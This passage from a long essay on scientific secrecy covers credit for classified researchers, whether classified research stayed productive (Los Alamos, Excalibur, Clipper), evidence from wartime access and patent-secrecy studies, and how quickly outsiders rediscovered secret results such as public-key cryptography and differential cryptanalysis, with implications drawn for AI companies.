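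A nuclear test was also the nearest thing designers had to a professional examination. A senior designer told the anthropologist that lawyers had the bar exam and doctors medical boards, but in weapons design "the important people were tested by nuclear test experience". Colleagues could see that a device had worked even if they disagreed with the designer's theory. When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, younger designers lost this way of proving themselves.

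Older designers then began to retire without having fully written down what they knew. The anthropologist watched one retiree annotate data from a 1980s test, because people without test experience might not know what had affected the readings. "This is all in my head," the retiree said. One group of measurement specialists lost most of its members to retirement between 1996 and 2000. Scientists had less reason to write for strangers when colleagues could ask them directly and gave them credit in conversation. Open researchers, by contrast, have to explain a method well enough for people who have never met them.

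The laboratories responded by recording interviews and archiving documents, but secrecy made this harder too. Critics warned in 1999 that a searchable database of weapons knowledge would be extraordinarily valuable to spies, and the laboratories never built it. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* argues that documents and recordings could preserve only part of the knowledge, because much of it was tacit.

Los Alamos designers also set up a two-year classified training programme called TITANS. Each student wrote a thesis that other experts reviewed, and defended it before senior designers. The programme gave new designers a formal qualification to replace the one that testing had provided. Their teachers still passed on reputations by filling technical lectures with stories about brilliant solutions and embarrassing failures.

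### Prizes, patents and Soviet honours

Governments sometimes honoured secret scientists in public without explaining what they had done. In 2003 the US Department of Energy gave its Enrico Fermi Award to Seymour Sack, a retired Livermore weapons designer, and to Raymond Davis and John Bahcall, who had studied neutrinos from the sun. Sack's citation praised his work on the reliability of nuclear weapons, but the designs remained secret, whereas anyone could read what Davis and Bahcall had published. Outsiders can learn from such a prize that experts admire someone, but they have to trust the experts' judgement.

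A patent names the inventor and describes the invention, so it can establish who had the idea first. An inventor normally publishes the idea in return for a temporary monopoly on using it. When a government keeps the patent secret, the inventor gets no publicity or market, only a dated record and perhaps a claim to compensation. Sealed or encrypted records could give AI researchers similar evidence that they had an idea first.

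William Friedman, who led US Army codebreakers before the Second World War, applied for a patent on a cipher machine in 1933. The Patent Office granted it in 2000, 31 years after his death. Congress had paid him $100,000 in 1956 for inventions that secrecy had prevented him from selling. It later paid the same amount to two other American cryptologists, Laurance Safford and Frank Rowlett. These payments took special acts of Congress, so they were a poor model for rewarding people routinely.

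Officials on the wartime atomic bomb project also filed secret patents, mainly to protect the government's rights. Scientists signed over their inventions for a nominal dollar. Feynman later wrote that he had insisted on being paid his, for ideas that included a nuclear-powered aircraft. An aircraft company eventually offered him a job running its research on such aircraft because it had seen his name on the patent, though he had given the idea very little thought. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons, but it let inventors apply to the new Atomic Energy Commission for an award.

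Soviet rewards were more generous. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the government gave leading scientists medals, money, cars and country houses under an unpublished decree. Neighbours could see the cars and houses but had no official explanation for them.

Sakharov received a public honour mainly for secret work. In October 1953, two months after the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb based on his ideas, the Academy of Sciences elected him a full member at 32. Candidates usually became corresponding members first. Most academicians could not have read his weapons research, so they had to rely on senior colleagues who knew the programme.

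Sakharov's Academy seat was also useful outside weapons work. In 1964 he spoke at an Academy meeting against promoting an ally of Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories had badly damaged Soviet biology, and the members voted the candidate down. In 1980 the government exiled Sakharov to the city of Gorky for his political activities and took away his state honours, but it did not get the Academy to expel him. Few secret scientists gained such a strong public position, and his depended on the support of some of the most powerful people in Soviet science.

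### How far did the credit travel?

Credit for secret work could help a scientist move from one cleared employer to another. Defence contractors received 60% of the copies of the *Journal of Defense Research*, and the Pentagon received 34%, so an engineer who published there could impress readers at many companies and in government. This worked because the organisations served the same customer, which let cleared people in all of them read the work. AI companies compete with each other, so an internal report at one normally stays there. A researcher who joins a rival can't bring a copy, and the rival could get into legal trouble for reading it.

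Secret work earned less credit at universities. Scientists told Rosenthal that they could not list classified projects on a public CV, and that outside colleagues gradually lost track of them. One said, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." Some academics would not send drafts to people doing secret research, so these scientists also missed new work in their own fields. A Los Alamos scientist remembered being warned about this by a doctoral adviser before taking the job.

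The NSA's advice to visiting mathematicians shows the same problem. The agency assured university staff considering a sabbatical there that they could publish in its internal journal, *Cryptologic Quarterly*. To publish elsewhere, they would need the agency's approval, even after they left if the paper was directly related to their NSA research. They could never report classified techniques. Yet the NSA asked applicants for a complete list of their publications.

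Secrecy delayed public credit for some British researchers by decades. During the Second World War, the telephone engineer Tommy Flowers designed Colossus, an electronic computer that helped to break German ciphers. The government gave him £1,000, which reportedly did not cover the money he had put into the work himself. According to a widely told account, he later asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine. The bank refused because it did not believe the machine would work, and Flowers could not say that he had already built several. The government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, and the GCHQ mathematicians who invented public-key cryptography did not receive public credit until 1997.

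Some people did move successfully out of secret work. Mary Lynn Reed, a former chief of mathematics research at the NSA, left after 19 years for a senior post at the Rochester Institute of Technology, according to the NSA. In 2018 Reed had won an award for mathematics graduates of the University of Illinois. The NSA's *The Personal Side of Partnership with University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign* reports that the award recognised both classified and unclassified contributions. But Reed had published openly and had a senior job title that any university could understand. The NSA also had a reason to publicise someone who had done well after leaving.

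The lack of public credit therefore did the most harm to junior staff who later wanted to leave. Bethe had a strong public reputation before Los Alamos and could return to it afterwards. A new graduate still had to earn one, and might spend all the best years for doing so on secret work. People who stayed until retirement could do without outside credit, as long as their employer still wanted their skills.

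Declassification could restore some of what these scientists had lost, if it came soon enough. In 1950 *Physics Today* published an article by John Manley of Los Alamos and recommended it to scientists who had waited "helplessly" while officials decided whether to release their papers. Fusion researchers were luckier than most, because the United States and Britain declassified nearly all of their fusion work in 1958, and researchers could publish results from earlier in the decade while they were still active in the field.

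Employers can also give staff a qualification that doesn't reveal the work. Sandia created a year-long training programme for weapons engineers, and in 2001 it arranged for participants to earn 21 graduate credit hours from the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology. Engineers could put the credits towards a master's degree and show them to any employer.

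## Did research stay productive behind classification?

Secret laboratories built the atomic bomb and the first spy satellites, but they also spent years on weapons that never worked. Their results depended partly on how freely the people inside could talk to each other. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer argued about this with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme.

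### The Los Alamos colloquium

Groves wanted strict compartmentalisation, which he later called "the very heart of security". According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves also thought these limits kept people from working on other people's problems. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists as one crucial component among many. He was also building enormous factories, so he may have thought it reasonable to slow the scientists down a little.

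Oppenheimer accepted tight controls around the laboratory but insisted on free discussion inside it. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, by June 1943 people at Los Alamos could read any document that would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, but he urged people to think before they spoke. He started a technical colloquium, soon held weekly, where scientists heard about problems from across the laboratory. Groves complained that it covered too much of the wider project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

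The bomb project was hard to divide into compartments. In the summer of 1944 the scientists confirmed that plutonium made in reactors would start to explode too early in the design they had planned. The alternative was implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with a shell of ordinary explosives. It required theorists, metallurgists, explosives experts and electrical engineers to solve connected problems at the same time. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in August, and the device worked the following July.

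Feynman recalled that the army assigned technically trained young soldiers to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers were for. By his account, they solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they began working nights and inventing better methods, and they solved nine problems in three months. Feynman had also just taken over the group and changed how it scheduled its work, so knowing the purpose probably explains only part of the ninefold improvement.

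Classification did not prevent serious leaks. Two Los Alamos physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 official history in which project officials still believed they had stopped spies from getting any substantial information. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, Soviet scientists used Fuchs's plans as the blueprint for their first bomb and also learned through espionage which approaches did not work.

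Stricter compartments would probably not have stopped Fuchs, because he had to know the design of the implosion bomb to work on it. Los Alamos historians Carr and McGehee (2021) write in *The fourth atomic spy* that he had done a large share of the design work and understood the bomb as well as anybody. Bethe, his division leader, later told investigators that Fuchs hardly needed to ask questions to know what was going on. Oscar Seborer, an electrical technician who also spied for the Soviet Union, saw much less of the project and so had much less to give away. Compartmentalisation could limit the damage done by a spy in his position.

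Los Alamos had advantages that few secret projects have had. Quist notes in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that the Manhattan Project employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists of the United States, Britain and Canada, along with refugees from Europe, so the people best able to use a result or find a mistake in it were already inside. Even so, Groves told the Senate in 1946 that security perhaps sometimes made scientists less able to do their best work, though he thought security mattered more.

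### The Excalibur X-ray laser

Excalibur was a Livermore project to build an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The bomb would explode in space, and thin rods around it would turn some of the energy into narrow beams of X-rays in the instant before the blast destroyed the device. Each rod could point at a different Soviet missile.

Livermore tested a version of the laser underground in December 1983. According to Hoke's *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath*, the test met its immediate objectives but led to controversy. Within days Edward Teller, a co-founder of the laboratory, wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready to move from research to engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought this was badly wrong, because the tests had at most shown that the basic physics worked. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director,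 Roger Batzel, would not let him send it. A year later Teller told senior officials that a more advanced device, about the size of a desk, might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff objected again, without success, and resigned from his post in 1985.

The measurements were also in doubt. Livermore had judged the laser's brightness partly from the signal from beryllium mirrors. Scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos realised that radiation from the bomb could make the mirrors glow, which would make the beam look brighter than it was. When Livermore used different instruments in December 1985, it found that the beam was much weaker than the earlier readings had suggested. The public learned of Woodruff's complaints in 1987, and by the early 1990s the government had given up on the laser without building a weapon.

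Galison argued that the X-ray laser could not have survived open review. Cleared scientists did find the main problems fairly quickly, but their objections did not reach the officials who were hearing Teller's claims. Classification was not the only reason, since those officials had clearances and Batzel stopped the letters. In an open field, however, Woodruff could have published a criticism without Batzel's permission, and physicists elsewhere could have checked the measurements. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, complained that the laser's supporters could say what they liked about secret results while sceptics risked prison for answering them.

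### The flaw in Clipper

The NSA designed Clipper, a telephone encryption chip that the US government announced in 1993. The chip scrambled calls with a secret algorithm called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could combine the parts and listen to a call.

For this to work, each chip had to transmit a 128-bit block of data that helped the police find the key for that call. The block included a 16-bit checksum, a short number that the receiving chip used to test whether the block was genuine. If the test failed, the chip refused to decrypt the call.

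In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, examined a prototype card that used the same system. Its checksum was only 16 bits long, so a block of random data had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the test. Blaze showed that a user who knew nothing about how Skipjack worked could have a computer try random blocks until the card accepted one, which took roughly 40 minutes on average. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption, and the block would be useless to the police.

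The NSA replied that the delay made the trick impractical for telephone calls. That was fair for live conversations, but less so for email or stored files. Clipper soon failed anyway, mainly because few people wanted to buy a telephone whose keys the government held.

The secret algorithm, Skipjack, was much better than the system around it. In 1993 the government let five outside cryptographers examine Skipjack in secret, and they reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. After the NSA published it in 1998, academics soon found attacks on slightly weakened versions, but not on the full cipher. The agency evidently knew how to design a cipher in secret. Blaze found the flaw in a part of the system that the five reviewers' report did not cover.

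### What insiders thought

Quist's job was to classify information, but he harshly criticized classification's effect on research. He thought errors caused by weak peer review might be among its most expensive consequences. A classified report may reach only a few readers, none of them expert enough to review it properly. In open laboratories, some scientists act as "gatekeepers" who pick up ideas from outside and pass them on in conversation. Quist found no sign of this in classified work, where people relied mostly on written reports and could not always discuss a problem even with a cleared colleague down the corridor.

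Quist also quoted a research manager at a weapons laboratory who saw "far more progress" in unclassified fields than in classified ones, and cited an estimate that security could account for up to half the cost of a classified development project. These are opinions and rough guesses, and he admitted that nobody had measured the indirect costs well. Unclassified fields also have many more scientists, so they would probably advance faster even if secrecy did no harm.

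At a 2010 meeting that Kleppner describes in *Secrecy and Physics*, the physicist William Happer, who had worked at the Department of Energy and belonged to JASON, argued more specifically that secrecy interferes with the feedback all large projects need. Programme managers do not like to let others look at their work, and reviewers often come from the same small community or even from the programme itself. Los Alamos and Livermore did well, in his view, because each vigorously reviewed the other. He contrasted them with Defense Department and CIA programmes that had failed without independent review. Excalibur partly supports Happer, since Los Alamos scientists helped find the fault in the measurements, but a rival's review is less useful if a director can stop the results from going further.

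Diana Hollis, head of the classification office at Los Alamos National Laboratory, took a more positive view in the laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), crediting the Manhattan Project's success to "a true classification culture". Hollis had a professional interest in saying so, as scientists do in complaining about rules. Hollis's view is compatible with Oppenheimer's, because a laboratory can withhold information from outsiders and still let its own staff talk to each other.

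### Scientists cut off from other people's research

Economists have used the First World War to measure what scientists lose when they can't follow research elsewhere. After 1914, foreign journals arrived late or not at all, and international conferences stopped or admitted scientists from only one side. Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied how these disruptions affected 8,734 university scientists between 1905 and 1930.

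Judging by citations, the flow of knowledge between the two sides did fall. The share of citations going to recent research from the opposing side dropped by about 85%, relative to research from home. It is more likely that scientists did not know about the new work than that they refused to cite their enemies, because citations to enemy research from before the war did not show the same drop.

Some fields had depended on the other side much more than others. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to work from what became the opposing side, mostly Germany. For American biologists the figure was only 6%. If losing access to foreign research did harm, the biochemists' output should have fallen further. In simplified form, Iaria and colleagues estimated

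publications = *a* + *t* + *b* × (reliance on the other side's best research) × (1 after 1914, 0 before) + other factors

where *a* is a constant for each scientist, as in Stern's salary equation, and *t* is a constant for each year, which absorbs anything that affected all scientists in that year. Reliance is the share of a field's pre-war citations that went to the other side's most cited 1% of papers. The estimate of *b* was −1.73, measured in standard deviations of yearly publications, so fields that had relied more on the other side lost more.

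For American biochemists, this meant about 0.15 fewer papers each per year in leading journals, a fall of 33% compared with fields such as American biology. Italian physicists, who had been among the most dependent on research from the other side, published 55% less than they would have if their field had relied only on leading research from home.

Scientists' output depended most on access to the best research. When Iaria and colleagues measured reliance on the top 3% of papers instead of the top 1%, *b* shrank to −0.78, and when they used the top 5%, it shrank to −0.38. The most productive scientists also had a far larger drop in papers than the others. Among scientists who had relied on the other side's research, output had not recovered by 1930.

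War disrupts science in many other ways, but the results held when the economists accounted for deaths and fighting in each country, and when they left out chemists, who were the most involved in weapons work. This is good evidence that losing access to other people's research makes scientists less productive. It does not measure the effect of working in a secret laboratory, where scientists can usually read everything outsiders publish.

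### Patents locked away in wartime

The inventions that the US Patent Office kept secret during the Second World War are a closer match, because their owners could still read other people's work but could not share their own. From 1940, the office could order inventors to keep an application secret and could withhold the patent for as long as it saw a danger. Gross (2022) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that the office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors who broke the orders could go to prison. The government cancelled nearly all of the orders at once in November 1945.

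Officials had picked out important inventions to keep secret, and those patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as other patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore could not measure the effect of secrecy by simply comparing the two groups. Most secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for years, but one from 1945 only for months. Gross compared the secret patents from each year with ordinary patents of the same type and age, then looked at whether the secret ones did worse when they had been hidden for longer.

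Secrecy delayed later work that built on secret patents, at least when the patents came from companies and inventors without government research contracts. Secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret for longer, and they received about 1.65 times as many citations. The gap came from citing patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original, and it faded for later ones. Gross describes this as a lost generation of inventions, although other people did eventually build on the ideas.

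Secrecy had no measurable effect on citations to government research contractors' inventions. These firms could ask permission to show their inventions to military suppliers, and their customer already knew what they were working on. Small firms without a government contract did worst. Those with a high share of secret inventions were more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross could not be certain whether they had stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents.

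Gross also looked at product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents.

The orders kept the inventions hidden, as the government intended. New technical words from the titles of secret patents stayed rare in books and other patents during the war, then spread suddenly in 1945. Much of the harm therefore fell on people who never knew the inventions existed. Patent citations are an imperfect measure of this harm. Examiners added most citations at the time, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that the second inventor had read about the first.

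### Could secrecy make research bolder?

The political scientists Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* (*International Organization*) that secrecy can help research, because secret agencies can try ideas that open ones would reject untested. Their argument concerns internal secrecy, where researchers hide their work from their own managers.

They imagine a researcher with a risky idea and a manager who would have to approve it. Testing the idea could bring blame, for instance for wasting money or harming someone, and putting it into use could bring more. Whoever makes a decision takes most of the blame, and the other person takes a smaller share. In an open agency, the researcher needs permission even for a first test, so the manager risks most of the blame at both stages. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the test alone and ask for approval only if it goes well.

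Suppose that the test has a 20% chance of succeeding, and that a successful project would be worth 10 points. Approving the test costs 1 point in blame, approving the finished project costs 6, and a bystander pays a quarter of either cost. The expected gains are then:

| Who decides to run the test? | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, openly | 0.2 × (10 − 6) − 1 | −0.2 |
| Researcher, secretly | 0.2 × (10 − 1.5) − 1 | +0.7 |

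The manager would refuse, but the researcher would go ahead, even though both want the same thing and face the same losses. The manager also does better by not finding out. As a bystander, the manager loses only 0.25 points from the test and can expect a net gain of 0.2 × (10 − 6) − 0.25, or 0.55. Joseph and Poznansky call this "don't ask, don't tell". They predict that secret agencies will drop more of their ideas after testing them, but that a few of the remaining ideas will be radical successes.

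The first case is MKULTRA, the CIA's search for methods of mind control, which began in 1953. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb $300,000 without the usual financial controls and learned little about how he used it. Gottlieb's team gave people LSD without their knowledge. After nearly a decade, Gottlieb concluded that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful.

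MKULTRA is good evidence that secrecy lets people do research their managers would be afraid to approve. But it produced nothing the CIA could use and did terrible harm, so it gives little reason to think secrecy makes research productive. It also fits badly with the model's prediction that managers who learn the details of a controversial experiment will stop it. Frank Olson, an army employee, died after the team secretly gave him LSD. Dulles criticised Gottlieb's judgement in a letter, but the experiments continued.

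The second case, the CORONA spy satellite, was a success. The Air Force had started a satellite programme, but nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit, and the Air Force's civilian head, Donald Quarles, worried about wasting money. He would not let the team build even a mock-up without his approval. Members of the team proposed cancelling the programme publicly and restarting it in secret under the CIA. CORONA returned its first film in August 1960, after about a dozen failures that an open programme might not have survived.

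The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, after the team had made its proposal but before President Eisenhower approved CORONA. Sputnik proved that satellites could work and made American officials desperate to have one. Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after Sputnik as a separate case, which leaves out Eisenhower's approval, the decision that matters most for their argument. Nobody had hidden the project from Eisenhower, who approved it himself. The Air Force programme was also classified, and neither programme published its work. They differed in how many officials could interfere.

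The model may still be right about some projects, but it has little bearing on withholding results from the public. A company can leave a finding unpublished while its managers know everything about it. Private companies also punish failed gambles less than government agencies do, as Joseph and Poznansky acknowledge, so company researchers have less need to hide a risky idea.

### Money, urgency, talent and open literature

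Successful secret projects usually had advantages besides secrecy. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and recruited many of the best physicists alive during a war they were afraid of losing. Those advantages probably explain its success better than secrecy does. Secrecy isn't to blame for every failure either, since open research also produces plenty of bad ideas.

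Fusion research is a useful comparison because it began in secret and later became open, with many of the same people and laboratories. After declassification in 1958, scientists from rival countries could compare machines. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a design called the tokamak performed far better than Western ones. Many Western scientists doubted this, so a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed the result in 1969. Princeton converted its main machine into a tokamak the next year. If the field had still been secret, Princeton might have spent several more years on a worse design.

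Secret laboratories also benefit greatly from published research. In the 1970s, engineers at the aircraft company Lockheed were trying to design a plane that radar could hardly detect. One of them, Denys Overholser, read a translation of a 1962 paper on how edges scatter radio waves, which Soviet officials had let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish openly. The paper helped Overholser calculate how different shapes would appear on radar, and Lockheed built the F-117 stealth aircraft in secret. At the workshop recorded by the National Research Council, David Mao of the Carnegie Institution said that university scientists in high-pressure physics did not take part in classified work, but their theoretical knowledge had been very valuable to defence programmes.

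A single laboratory has a strong argument for secrecy. If it reads everything and publishes nothing, it avoids the losses that Iaria and colleagues measured, though it still misses the criticism and suggestions that outsiders would have given it. After a 1955 conference where American and Soviet scientists discussed atomic energy, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner warned that it would be hard to stay ahead if the other side learned everything the Americans knew and revealed nothing in return. Quist quotes them as a caution against his own case for openness.

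An AI company that withholds its best methods can still learn from its competitors' papers, but only as long as they keep publishing. If all the leading companies withhold their best methods, each loses access to the others' best work, much as American biochemists did in 1914. Staff who change employers would still carry some ideas between companies. The loss would also be smaller if the companies withheld only specific dangerous findings, because Iaria and colleagues found that most of the damage came from losing access to the best research, which was a small share of the total.

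## How often do outsiders rediscover secret results, and how soon?

In the cases with the most reliable dates, outsiders took between three months and about 16 years to rediscover a secret result. The delay seems to depend mostly on how many capable people are looking and whether they would recognize the result.

### Multiple discovery

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argued that such "multiples" are normal, and that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators work on the problem. An earlier Merton paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, made the stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Cavendish's unpublished findings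 support this, because later scientists made the same discoveries without having seen his work.

Merton also pointed out that the evidence is limited because historians know who independently made the same discovery, but usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed. So nobody can say how many people, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton wrote that a discovery may become "anything but inevitable" if too few such people work on it.

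Other historians doubt that the supposed multiples were the same discovery. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn named twelve pioneers of the conservation of energy. According to Katzir's *Employment Before Formulation* (2019), Kuhn thought only four of them had combined a general principle with quantitative applications. Yehuda Elkana later argued that the pioneers were working on different problems, with an English group interested in converting one kind of mechanical power into another and a mostly German group interested in animal heat and philosophy. Bowler and Morus (2020) also point out that the pioneers described their findings differently. The number of pioneers is unsettled too, and *Kuhn Revisited*, a recent conference paper, raises it to 20.

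This objection matters less for dangerous findings than for the history of ideas, because two attacks on the same cipher do the same damage even if their inventors describe them differently. But a rediscovery that lacks one crucial step may do no damage, so the original discoverers can keep their lead even after outsiders have the general idea.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects estimates of how often researchers independently make the same discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5% per project. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a confidential database before publishing, found that 2.9% of proteins were discovered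 independently more than once.

At these low rates, an abandoned idea often stays unpublished for decades. If it has a 2–3% chance each year of appearing in someone else's paper, it has a 54–67% chance of staying unpublished for 20 years. Clancy thinks important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people work on them. In the protein data, the most popular cluster received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If the chance of publication is 10% a year, the chance that an idea stays unpublished for 20 years falls to 12%. Hazardous findings are probably closer to the 10% case, since many people want them. For example, many would like to know how to break common encryption.

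Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same unevenness across science. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had each largely displaced an older paper, and counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as independent discoveries of the same idea. A few ideas had far more discoverers than they would under the Poisson distribution Merton had assumed, in which every idea attracts independent discoverers at the same average rate. The method is rough, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) also shows that one missing citation can swing a paper's disruptiveness score from one extreme to the other. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern in three other collections, including Merton's own 264 cases, so it is probably real.

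### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. Delivering keys to everyone who needed them was difficult for the armed forces. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ proved in a classified report that sharing a secret key beforehand was in principle unnecessary.

In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis traced the idea of non-secret encryption to a wartime telephone company report. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtract the noise, which only the receiver knew. Ellis realised that people could communicate securely without a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption. In his proof, the recipient picks a secret random number and uses a huge table to turn it into a public one. The sender scrambles the message with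 the public number, and only someone who knows the secret number can unscramble it. The tables would have been impossibly large, and Ellis, who admitted he was weak at number theory, left the practical version to others.

GCHQ's mathematicians took almost four years to find a workable method of non-secret encryption. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had been there for about six weeks, heard about the problem from his mentor and solved it at home that evening. He says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it helped that he did not realise how many people had already failed. His secret key was a pair of large prime numbers and the public key was their product, which is easy to calculate but very hard to split back into the primes. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) set out the method on 20 November. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague and childhood friend, wrote up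 a different method two months later. He then thought of a simpler one but did not write it up until August 1976.

By then outsiders were close behind. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general concept at a conference in New York, but they had no practical method. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre, describes what happened inside the agencies. In July Ellis wrote in a classified paper that the concept could work but that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to achieve it. About a month later Diffie and Hellman had a method almost identical to Williamson's simpler one. An NSA memo that October concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

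Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then found the method now called RSA. They circulated it in April 1977 and published it in a journal in February 1978. Ellis regarded Cocks's method as a special case of RSA and the differences as superficial, so this was nearly a pure rediscovery.

| Result | Written up at GCHQ | Public version | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
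| General concept | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Method based on prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Williamson's simpler method | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last lead was longer if counted from when Williamson had the idea, but Ellis doesn't say when that was. The dates in the table come mostly from papers that GCHQ itself released more than 20 years later. Schneier reported in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believed them. The NSA's 1976 memo, written when the agency had no reason to impress the public, also mentions Williamson's 1974 paper.

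GCHQ lost its lead to a few skilled outsiders who wanted the answer. They also went further than GCHQ in some areas. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message, and Ellis's history describes no earlier GCHQ work on them. Ellis also acknowledged that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated a family of methods that Hellman and Ralph Merkle published, although those turned out to be weak.

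GCHQ made little use of its lead. It told its allies about Cocks's method but decided, correctly in his view, that the method was too demanding for the computers of the time. Secrecy may still have helped the agencies by keeping strong encryption from the people they spied on. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that public-key products would make its analysts' work harder.

Secrecy kept the inventors from getting recognition for their work. Cocks learned about RSA from *Scientific American* over lunch, and could not tell outsiders that he had found it first. In 1982 Diffie visited Ellis and asked how he had come to invent the idea. According to Ellis's classified note of the meeting, Ellis replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* repeats a warmer version from the journalist Steven Levy, in which Ellis told Diffie, "you did more with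 it than we did".

GCHQ disclosed the work in December 1997, when Cocks was due to give a public talk on a related subject and the agency expected awkward questions. Ellis had died a month earlier. Cocks became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2015, the year Diffie and Hellman won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM kept a secret from the same period for much longer. In the early 1970s a team there designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The team had found a powerful way to attack ciphers and made sure DES could resist it.

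The attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, starts with two messages that differ in a way the attacker has chosen. DES repeatedly combines a message with parts of the secret key, so an attacker who doesn't know the key soon can't follow a single message through the cipher. But DES combines both messages with the same key, which cancels out when the attacker looks only at the difference between them. Some differences are more likely than others to survive each round of scrambling. By encrypting many pairs and checking which differences come out, the attacker can work backwards to the key.

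Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After talking to the NSA, the team decided not to explain its design, because doing so would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage in cryptography.

Some of the ideas appeared publicly in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a simpler Japanese cipher called FEAL. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without revealing how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, using it against a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* soon showed how widely it applied. IBM's lead was about 14 years for part of the idea and 16 for the rest.

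Outsiders could have rediscovered the attack sooner, since they had the full specification of DES from 1977. IBM's silence made many of them suspect a hidden weakness, so they studied the cipher closely and even worked out several of the secret design rules. But IBM had built DES to defeat this attack, which made the attack hard to discover by studying DES. Biham and Shamir say in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) that another cipher, FEAL, prompted the first version of their attack. FEAL was more vulnerable, and the rediscovery came within a few years of its becoming available.

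The designers of FEAL and several other ciphers did not know about a danger that IBM and the NSA understood. Den Boer needed at most 10,000 chosen messages to break the first version of FEAL, whereas the best attack on DES needed more than 100 trillion. Users of the weaker ciphers were exposed to anyone who knew the secret, which may have been an advantage for the NSA.

Because Biham and Shamir had rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, Coppersmith revealed shortly before their book went to press that the IBM team had already known about it. When they asked him whether it was the strongest attack on DES that the team knew, he would not answer.

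### Hydrogen bombs

The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in November 1955, after a more limited device in 1953. Britain followed in November 1957, China in June 1967 and France in August 1968. The American lead was about 3 years over the Soviet Union, 5 over Britain, and 15 to 16 over China and France.

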